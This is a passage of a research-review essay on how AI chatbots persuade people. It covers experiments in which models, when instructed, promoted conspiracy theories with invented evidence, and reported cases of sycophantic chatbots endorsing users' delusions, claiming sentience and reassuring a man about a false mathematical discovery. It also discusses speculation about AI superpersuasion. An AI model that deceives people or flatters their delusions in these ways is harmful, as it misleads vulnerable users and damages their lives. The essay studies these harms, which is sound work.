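GPT-4o's standard safeguards made almost no difference. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and people came away believing the theory less. A developer can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but three of the four newer models in the table mostly followed them.

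Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its effect by more than half when it promoted a theory, but hardly weakened it when it argued against one. This was partly because in about 15% of conversations the model didn't really argue for the theory it was meant to promote, often because the accurate facts it presented were evidence against it. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect.

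The accuracy rule didn't eliminate the effect, because a model can mislead people with true statements. It can mention a real government secret, leave out the context and let the listener draw the wrong conclusion. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory still raised belief by about 11 points.

Corrections worked very well, at least when they came immediately. One participant was 49% confident that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied some invented evidence, their confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation, in which the AI rebutted the false claims. This was an extreme case, but in the first experiment the correction lowered average belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

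The conditions for correction were unusually good. Participants read a notice that the AI might have lied to them, then talked to a second chatbot that had the whole transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Someone who picks up a false belief elsewhere might not hear a correction until months later, from a person they distrust. The result shows that a few minutes of persuasion didn't make people stubborn, but not how easily anyone could correct them later.

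In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22. After Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for the theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of those increases was clearly distinguishable from chance.

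People may have felt less sure than their ratings suggested, or they may have worried about looking foolish. Posts by people whose private belief had not moved the way the AI argued showed the same asymmetry, which gives some support to the second explanation. Nobody published anything, so the experiment measured only what people said they would do.

Some people were much easier to persuade than others. Costello and colleagues estimated the gap in belief between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it. The gap was 39 points in the most easily persuaded quarter of participants and 17.5 points in the least easily persuaded quarter. People who trusted AI moved more, while frequent users of AI and people with more education moved somewhat less. Politics, religiosity and age made no reliable difference. Prior leanings may still matter, because the researchers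 had excluded everyone with a firm opinion on the theory.

### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. On a 0-to-100 scale, people who had a persuasive conversation agreed with the AI's position an average of 9.4 points more than a control group who didn't have one.

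GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a dialogue than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Larger models were also modestly more persuasive, and using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were presumably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the training that followed the newer version's initial training.

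The researchers then tried to train models to persuade. They used more than 56,000 past conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat a version of GPT-4o. Persuasive AI may therefore be available to people with far less money than the leading companies.

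Giving the models personal information so that they could tailor their arguments to each person, which many people worry about, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Telling them to provide a lot of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to the listener's moral values, or using the sort of questions that canvassers asked on doorsteps in Miami, worked worse than the basic instruction.

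Across all the versions they tested, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), who tested seven newer models on 19,145 people, did not find that telling models to use information made them more persuasive in general. The models were still more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Recent models may already use plenty of facts without being told to, or the instruction may suit some models better than others.

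Changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. About 81% of all the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate, but when the newer GPT-4o was told to use lots of information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one of the experiments. A model trying to produce 25 facts in ten minutes presumably runs out of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had initially disagreed, but that nearly 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

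### AI against debaters and canvassers

A shift of 10 or 15 points is hard to judge without knowing how far a skilled person could shift beliefs in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them for an average of eight hours. The best could win £1,000.

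| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place, but it didn't clearly improve their results. The AI's average was also higher than the estimate for any individual debater, tournament winner or member of the public, so the human averages don't seem to obscure a few exceptionally persuasive people. In text conversations with strangers, the AI was clearly more persuasive than the best humans the researchers could find.

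Text chat favors a chatbot over a human debater. Debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI sent nearly 300 words almost instantly. The software also stopped people from pasting in prepared material or typing while they waited for an answer. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way.

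Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from how many claims it could fit into a conversation. The limits reduced its average from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to 12, and people's ratings fell most for how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Groups of human and AI persuaders that made more claims also changed opinions more.

This explanation is probably partly right, but it can't be complete. Coaching raised the debaters' average by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies they made fewer than five per conversation afterwards. They matched the slowed-down AI with less than half as many claims, so they must have been better at something else. The limits also changed both the length and speed of the AI's messages, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more claims from that of a long, rapid and confident reply.

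The result that looks most like conversion is that 48% of people who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with different groups of humans. These figures count anyone who crossed the middle of the scale, however slightly. Some people would have crossed without any persuasion, because they had no settled view and answered differently the second time. If 10% would have done so, the AI's persuasion rate among opponents would be (48 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 42%.

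That would still be an extraordinary rate by the standards of missionaries or Nazi radio, but the task is much easier. A reasonable person can support or oppose most government policies, and many voters have barely thought about them. Persuading someone on a policy question usually means giving them reasons they hadn't heard. They would have to give up much of what they already know to believe that a spaceship is coming.

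AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. This shows that AI can influence behavior as well as answers on a scale, although giving 21 pence to a respected charity requires no unusual belief.

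### How long the changes last

Most of the effect on political opinions fades. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the study that compared AI with debaters and canvassers, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers showed a lasting effect on donations when participants had a second chance to donate, about four and a half months after the first.

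A well-known earlier experiment found much more durable changes. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average and showed no sign of recovering after two months. The result surprised many psychologists, who had thought that evidence rarely changed conspiracy believers' minds.

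The difference may come from what people hear and read after the conversation. Somebody who changes their mind about a tax will probably hear the opposing arguments again on the news, but somebody who stops believing that the moon landings were faked may never hear a good argument for the theory again, and what they look up will support their new view.

If that explanation is right, we can infer little from the 2024 result about how long a false belief would last. If a chatbot talked someone into a conspiracy theory, they could find contrary evidence whenever they looked into it, or they might find an online community that sustained the belief. Because Costello and colleagues had to correct the false claims before participants left, nobody has measured which is more common.

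### Committed believers

Experiments that start with uncertain people don't show whether AI can change firm views. The evidence on committed conspiracy believers comes only from attempts to talk them out of their theories. In the 2024 experiment, belief weakened even among people who said the theory was important to how they understood the world. But only about a quarter of the believers dropped below the middle of the scale, so most still thought the theory more likely true than false.

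In the experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026), believers' level of belief started at about 80 out of 100 and typically fell by about 10 points. Warning them that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and neither did making its answers much shorter. The effect shrank sharply only when the AI was told not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

AI can also reduce belief in a conspiracy theory before much evidence is available. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited believers within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. Talking with an AI lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts. Belief fell at least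 as much among the strongest believers as among the others.

The public knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on facts and arguments than it does with older theories, and more on urging people to wait for evidence and asking what would change their minds. Its success suggests that persuasion doesn't always require many facts, although pointing out that a theory has no evidence is still an appeal to evidence.

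The follow-ups to these two experiments gave mixed results. Two months after the first shooting, people who had talked with the AI were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on Trump's life. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, people who had talked with the AI were as suspicious as other participants about a later attack on a Latter-day Saint church, but they scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

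Firm believers are therefore less resistant than many people assumed, but they still believe after a shift from 80 to 70. There is no equivalent evidence that AI can move firm sceptics towards a conspiracy theory. These sceptics usually have good reasons as well as strong opinions, so we can't assume that a dishonest AI could move them by the same 10 points.

### Whether the need for facts protects people

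The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive* (2025), thinks these results are good news. He argues that AI persuades people the same way other people do, by giving evidence and making arguments. A model that starts lying will lose people's trust and become less able to persuade them. People will also keep hearing other views and encountering the facts. He writes that someone might persuade them of a falsehood for a while, but whoever's case best fits the truth will have the advantage.

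After the comparison with debaters came out, Stafford made the point more strongly, writing that because persuasion needs evidence, in the end it can't stray far from "what can reasonably be claimed about reality" (quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, 2026).

Stafford is right that these models mostly persuade by offering what looks like evidence. That protects people from false beliefs only if they can tell real evidence from fake, and participants generally couldn't. In the comparison with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. In the conspiracy experiments,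 more than 80% of the claims Grok and Gemini made for the theories were false, but belief in the theories still rose by 16 to 21 points.

Stafford points out that telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive in the 2025 political experiments. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison could hardly have detected a benefit from lying. The comparison also tested whether lies persuade better than the truth, while a dishonest persuader only needs them to persuade about as well.

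The conspiracy experiments support Stafford better, because their accuracy rule cut the effect of promoting a theory by more than half. The two results are compatible because most policy questions have plenty of true facts on both sides, so a persuader gains little by inventing more. Far fewer true facts support a false conspiracy theory, so a model that can't lie soon runs short of them. Stafford's limit therefore seems to hold for models that stick to the truth, but much more weakly for those that don't.

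People can use accurate facts to argue for a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. William Miller predicted the end of the world using a real Persian decree, a real verse from Daniel and some simple arithmetic, and an AI could produce many calculations like his.

His prediction that people will stop trusting unreliable models has also been partly tested. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants argued for right or wrong answers to scientific reasoning questions, and participants then learned the correct answer. Participants came to rely less on the misleading assistant, but after it had been wrong four times in a row, it still persuaded them 61% of the time. Those who noticed that something was wrong couldn't tell whether the assistant was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them.

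That experiment gave people quick, certain feedback, which they rarely get on a secret plot or a prophecy about the distant future. Without such feedback, trust may not fall at all, since people became more trusting of AI after hearing a case for a conspiracy theory.

Stafford's most convincing point is that persuasion seldom happens in isolation. Immediate corrections reversed the conspiracy beliefs, and most of the effect on political opinions disappeared within months of ordinary life. This protection depends on continuing to hear from people who disagree, as most people do but the recruits at the farm near Boonville did not.

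### Beyond one conversation with a paid volunteer

Nearly all these experiments paid people to have one text conversation and give it their attention. In the comparison with debaters, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Stafford doubts that most people give opposing views that much sincere attention in daily life. Paying volunteers also removes the stage at which human persuaders lose most of their audience. Missionaries, for example, have to find people willing to listen before they can try to persuade them.

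*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which people used an AI assistant for their own purposes. For one group, the assistant also tried to bring up arguments about universal basic income when the conversation offered an opening. Only 44% of that group ever had a conversation in which it argued its side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person over the eight weeks. If those conversations had shifted the views of the people who had them by 2 points, the average for the whole group would have shifted by less than 1. The experiment is good evidence that occasional covert arguments from an assistant don't change political views much, but it doesn't show what regular, open argument would do.

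*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated conversations more directly. In the study, 770 Italians each talked with the same AI model about the same subject, such as climate change, once a week for four weeks. People who began with strong convictions mostly kept them. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to say the conversations had changed their opinion.

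That paper's title overstates the evidence. The study had no comparison group that talked about something else, and the researchers measured conviction only after each conversation, so they could not detect any change during the first one. The software also suggested replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which would make people more critical than usual. Still, the study found no sign that convictions collapsed during four weeks of discussion.

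Four conversations are also far fewer than human recruiters use. Guests at the Unification Church's longer workshops spent up to 21 days with members who befriended them, and many people who joined cults had already begun to lose touch with everyone else. No experiment has given an AI that much time with someone or tested whether people would come to love and trust it as followers do a prophet. For ethical reasons, none is likely to try this with a false belief.

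The experiments also compared AI only with strangers. A friend or a respected minister might do much better than a debater, as the missionary records suggest, and a charismatic speaker might do better in front of a crowd than in a chat window. The results also exclude people who would never agree to discuss politics with a stranger online.

These experiments also didn't test whether people would give up something valuable because of a false belief. Camping's followers turned down $500 because they expected the world to end, and Bo and Peep's recruits gave away their possessions. The most any participant gave up after talking with an AI was a £1 bonus, which went to Save the Children.

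## Reports of people forming unsupported beliefs with AI chatbots in ordinary use

Some people have lost jobs and marriages over beliefs that grew during weeks of conversation with a chatbot. Since 2025 journalists and doctors have reported many such cases, often under the label "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, which are beliefs that don't change when the person meets contrary evidence. People apply the term "AI psychosis", which isn't a diagnosis, both to patients who needed a hospital and to users who believed something very unlikely for three weeks and then stopped believing it.

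### What users came to believe

One of the larger collections of reports comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who think a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that the group gathered between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from users, and most of the rest came from relatives and partners. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions, although they agreed only moderately on which ones.

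Of those 102 people, 47 believed the AI was conscious, 18 had religious beliefs, 17 had mystical ideas about technology, and 16 thought they had made a scientific discovery. Some of these beliefs are much less supported than others. Philosophers seriously debate whether an AI could be conscious, but few would defend the claim that a user had woken up their own copy of ChatGPT.

People often acted on their beliefs, or at least their lives changed a great deal. A third of the 185 accounts mentioned a relationship breaking down, and 17% mentioned someone losing a job. Four described a death by suicide. Everyone who wrote to the group already thought a chatbot had done harm, so these percentages can't show how common such outcomes are among ordinary users.

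In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chatbot logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. Nine of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, for example about faster-than-light travel, and nine contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. One user went from supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics to writing as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions.

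### Three cases

*Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, New York Times, 2025) describes the best-known case of a supposed discovery. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lived near Toronto and had no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi. Over the next three weeks he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he wrote to officials to warn them. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and it reassured him every time. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real close to zero.

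*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic. She began using GPT-4o after 36 hours without sleep, while taking a prescription stimulant. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. On a later sleepless night, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

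Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could talk to her brother. The delusion disappeared after a week of treatment that included antipsychotics. It came back three months later, after she had stopped taking them, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while traveling.

The third patient was a 13-year-old girl in London. Her parents found thousands of messages she had sent to a chatbot over the previous three months. According to *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026), the chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur and was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. She also had a fever and hadn't slept for a week, so a physical illness could have contributed.

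Brooks's case is the clearest example of a chatbot helping to persuade someone, because he kept checking the claim and gave it up when he got an honest answer. In the two hospital cases, lack of sleep makes it hard to say how much the chatbot contributed. Lack of sleep can trigger psychosis, but it can also result from talking to a chatbot all night.

### Groups around AI personas

Most of these people talked to their chatbot alone, but some tried to involve others. The user who wrote as a prophet, for example, tried to found a church. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes a woman who hoped to meet a soulmate, and private hopes like hers are probably more typical.

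The nearest thing to a movement appeared on Reddit and similar sites in 2025. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes users who believed they had awakened a named character inside their chatbot, and who posted manifestos and poems it had written. Spirals were a recurring symbol, and people began to call the beliefs "spiralism". Some users also shared "seeds", prompts they hoped would bring out the same character in other people's chatbots.

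One person in the study by Moore and colleagues used a similar technique in private, asking the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality and then pasting the message into one new conversation after another. The chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

Nobody seems to have counted the members of these groups. The number of posts is a poor guide, because the models wrote much of the text and one user can publish a lot of it. Some users were probably playing a game. Most posters seem to have bonded with their own chatbot before finding the group. Religious recruits, by contrast, usually make friends in a group before they accept its teachings. That suggests the chatbot groups do more to sustain beliefs than to spread them, though there's little evidence either way.

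### How a conversation could strengthen a belief

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities and heavy use interact with two features of chatbots: hallucination, which means making things up, and sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Combined with the chat logs, their proposal gives roughly this sequence:

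1. A user raises an unusual idea, perhaps while lonely, grieving or short of sleep.
2. The chatbot agrees with it or praises it.
3. The chatbot elaborates, adding details and reasons why the idea matters.
4. The user spends more time on the conversation and less with people who might disagree.
5. The user becomes surer and returns with a stronger version of the idea, which the chatbot then has in front of it when it writes its next reply.

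There is good evidence that chatbots agree with users and elaborate on their ideas. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 37.5% of the chatbot's messages described users or their ideas as having grand significance. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for potential distortions of reality in a much wider range of real conversations and found that these more often involved chatbots validating what users already believed than inventing falsehoods. Users commonly sought this validation and built on it.

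The evidence about isolation is weaker. Morrin and colleagues found isolation in 57% of the accounts they analysed, but the rate was about 31% in users' own accounts and 84% in accounts by other people. The form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had withdrawn from real relationships, which probably raised the second figure. Many of these people may also have been lonely before they started, since companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot.

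Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested whether the loop between user and chatbot runs in both directions. They used essentially the same chat logs as Moore and colleagues and labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. Even after accounting for the user's own past messages, the chatbot's past messages helped to predict what the user would write next, by a margin far too large to be chance.

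Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but it faded fast. The chatbot's effect on users started at less than a quarter of that strength but faded more slowly, and was the larger of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's effect on itself was the most important. On average, its own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion. This makes sense because a language model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, including any nonsense it has already agreed to.

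The chatbot's messages could predict a user's growing conviction without contributing to it if something else, such as a developing mania, was the cause. All 19 users had also become delusional, so a better test would include people who received the same flattery but did not.

### New illness, worse illness or new content

Doctors interpret the cases in different ways. A chatbot might cause delusions in someone who wouldn't otherwise have had them, worsen an illness that had already begun, or just supply the subject matter of a delusion, as other technologies have done. In 1919 a psychoanalyst described patients who believed that a machine was controlling them, in one version through invisible wires attached to the bed. Caldwell and Ho point out in *Machine madness* (2025) that delusions often reflect whatever society is talking about.

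The case of the woman who looked for her brother shows how hard it is to choose. Pierre and colleagues describe her psychosis as new, and they concluded from her chat logs that the chatbot had helped to form the delusion. But she also had depression, took a stimulant and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Her second episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which suggests that she might have become ill at some point anyway.

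A chatbot can worsen an illness that something else clearly started. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose mania came from drugs. The chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

The best systematic evidence comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), Zachary Bergson and colleagues examined the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and was only the object of the delusion in 6. In the other 4, it might have played a larger part, either by triggering the illness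 or by helping to create the delusion.

The study also found 28 other patients with delusions about AI and no recorded use of a chatbot. So "new content" explains some cases. But 61% of the patients with a link to chatbot use were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages are especially vulnerable because they are desperate to understand what is happening to them, and a chatbot will always offer an explanation. Another possible reason is that first-episode patients tend to be younger, and younger people use chatbots more.

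The best-supported reading of most hospital cases is that the chatbot worsened beliefs the patient already had. That role isn't trivial, since many people have odd ideas that never take over their lives. But the raters had to rely on doctors' notes, which may contain little about what the chatbot wrote.

### How often it happens

In October 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15%, with some overlap, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. There seems to be no newer public estimate. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at more than a billion a week. If the old shares still hold, the figures would be

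0.0007 × 1,000,000,000 = 700,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania

0.0015 × 1,000,000,000 = 1.5 million people a week with possible signs of heightened attachment

The first number is alarming, but it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has made psychotic, partly because some of the people it counts aren't psychotic. OpenAI warns that screening for something so rare will produce false alarms. If the system correctly flags 2 users in every 10,000 and wrongly flags another 5, it will report 0.07%, even though five of every seven people flagged don't have these symptoms. The system will also miss some people who do.

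A weekly share can't be turned into a yearly one either. The total for a year could be anywhere from 700,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 36 million, if different people did each week.

Most importantly, people develop psychosis for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia. Among a billion typical people, more than 3 million would have it, and if only a fifth of them showed signs in their conversations in a given week, they would account for nearly all of the 700,000. *International Incidence of Psychotic Disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma et al., 2019) estimates that about 27 per 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. That is roughly 270,000 a year among a billion people, or 5,000 a week. Even if chatbots were harmless, thousands of ChatGPT's users would have a first episode every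 week, and some would talk to ChatGPT about it.

Estimating harm requires knowing how often similar people show the same signs without a chatbot, or with one that doesn't flatter them. If 0.06% of that comparison group showed them, for instance, the excess among chatbot users would be 0.01%, or 100,000 people a week. If 0.07% did, there would be no excess. Nobody has published such a comparison, so the available figures are consistent with either a serious problem or almost none.

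Clinics have recorded few cases. The 28 patients at Vanderbilt were about 1 in 7,700 of those who received mental health care there. The abstract of *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* makes clear that the true rate must be somewhat higher, because the researchers searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and would have missed anyone whose doctor never asked about chatbots. John Torous, a psychiatrist at a Boston hospital, expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that it never came.

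Clinics would also miss people like Brooks, who never needed a hospital. OpenAI's measure might miss them too, since it is designed to detect emergencies. False beliefs that stop short of psychosis are the most relevant to persuasion, and they could be much more common than any of these figures suggest.

### How this differs from religious recruitment

Unlike a missionary, a chatbot usually has no doctrine to spread, and the belief often starts with the user. One person ends up believing in a theory of physics and another in a message from a dead brother because those were the subjects they brought up.

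In many of these cases, the user is therefore more like the prophet than the convert. Sabbatai Zevi had thought he was the messiah for 17 years before Nathan of Gaza told him he was right. A chatbot can give anyone that kind of confirmation at any hour. But Nathan also had a reputation that persuaded other people, while a transcript of ChatGPT praising a user persuades hardly anyone else. This may be why so few of these beliefs have spread.

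Close bonds and intensive interaction are the two parts of the Lofland-Stark model that held up best in testing, and a chatbot can provide something like both without a group. In the chat logs, conversations continued on average more than twice as long after messages that expressed romantic interest as after other messages, though people who fall in love with a chatbot would presumably talk to it for longer anyway.

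Without a group, a believer has no friends to lose by giving up the belief and no one to help explain away a failure. We might therefore expect chatbot-related beliefs to be more fragile than religious ones. Brooks's lasted only three weeks, but the wider evidence is too thin to confirm the pattern. In the 84 accounts that gave a duration, symptoms had typically lasted four months, and some hadn't ended. Only 8 of the 185 accounts mentioned recovery, but the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about it.

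### What newer models have changed

Many of the cases involve GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI admitted that an update had made this model too sycophantic, and that month ChatGPT also became able to draw on a user's earlier conversations. Most of the Human Line Project's accounts that gave a starting date put it between that April and September. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Chatbot use was growing quickly throughout, and doctors were becoming more alert to it, so the timing is suggestive but not conclusive.

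Newer models behave better in tests. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts from real conversations with 18 users who had experienced delusions. Other models then wrote the next reply in each excerpt. The table shows how often those replies contained behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.

| Model | Replies with delusion-linked behaviour |
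|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70% |

The researchers chose these conversations because they had gone badly, so the rates are far higher than in normal use. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Grok 4.20, a recent model, did worst of the five.

In August 2026 Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between chatbots and users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Real users may be more persistent than simulated ones, but in two quite different tests the best recent models were much less likely than older ones to go along with users'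 delusions.

JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* describes a test of three versions of ChatGPT, all of which often responded inappropriately to messages with psychotic content. GPT-5 did better than the free version, which most people use.

Long conversations also remain a problem. In the tests by Moore and colleagues, adding 100 earlier messages to the conversation raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusion-linked behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after they accounted for what the chatbot had already said. Some users in their logs had exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

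It is too early to say whether better models have led to fewer cases. The Human Line Project received fewer reports of harms that began after September 2025, but the collection ended in February 2026, and families often take months to recognise the harm. The woman who looked for her brother became ill a second time after moving to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

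## What the human record implies about highly capable AI

When a chatbot strengthens an unsupported belief today, the belief usually came from the user. A much more capable AI might convince people of something that its owner, or the AI itself, had chosen in advance. People who debate this possibility often use the term "superpersuasion" for a persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the best human persuaders. Such an AI doesn't exist yet and can't be tested, so both sides argue largely from famous human cases.

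### Whether the best cult leaders mark a limit

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that anyone, including an AI, could be better at founding cults than the best cult leaders in history. On this view, an AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but probably not a "super-Hubbard" who could turn everyone into a devotee.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks the most extreme case seen so far is the most extreme possible. Socrates might have assumed that nothing could get colder than a winter night in Athens. There is a lowest temperature, but scientists needed careful experiments and a good theory to find it.

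Alexander also ranked Hitler, who joined a party of 55 members and became dictator of Germany, above Hubbard. He ranked Muhammad, who began by converting his own family and ruled Arabia when he died, above Hitler. He worried about an AI one level above Muhammad.

The historical record supports this ranking only weakly. Alexander mentions people who hated Hitler, went to a speech out of curiosity and came away devoted to him. Such people probably existed, but nobody collected stories about those who were unmoved. Selb and Munzert found that Hitler's visits hardly changed the vote, and even in July 1932 more than six in ten voters chose another party. Their data begin in 1927, so they can't rule out a remarkable effect on the smaller Munich crowds of the early 1920s.

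Alexander adds that historians estimate 90% of Germans still approved of Hitler during the war. By then the government had controlled the radio and schools for years and imprisoned its critics. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well Hitler would have persuaded people who could hear opposing views.

Muhammad's early preaching also won converts slowly. According to Muslim tradition, he preached in Mecca for about a decade and had at most a few hundred followers when he left for Medina in 622. Most Arabian tribes joined him only after he had become a successful ruler, and many broke away when he died, which suggests their allegiance was partly political. His successors' armies conquered Iran within about twenty years, but Bulliet's family trees suggest that fewer than 10% of the Iranian families that eventually converted had done so a century after the conquest.

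Alexander's levels measure how much power a movement gained, which depends on armies and governments as well as on persuasion. Hitler's higher level therefore doesn't show that he could convince a given listener more reliably than Hubbard could.

His point about the burden of proof still holds. Every prophet in history had one body, one voice and a human memory, and there's no reason to think the best of them marks the limit for a machine. But some limits depend on the audience. Even a perfect persuader might be unable to talk some people into some beliefs, just as a perfect player can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses.

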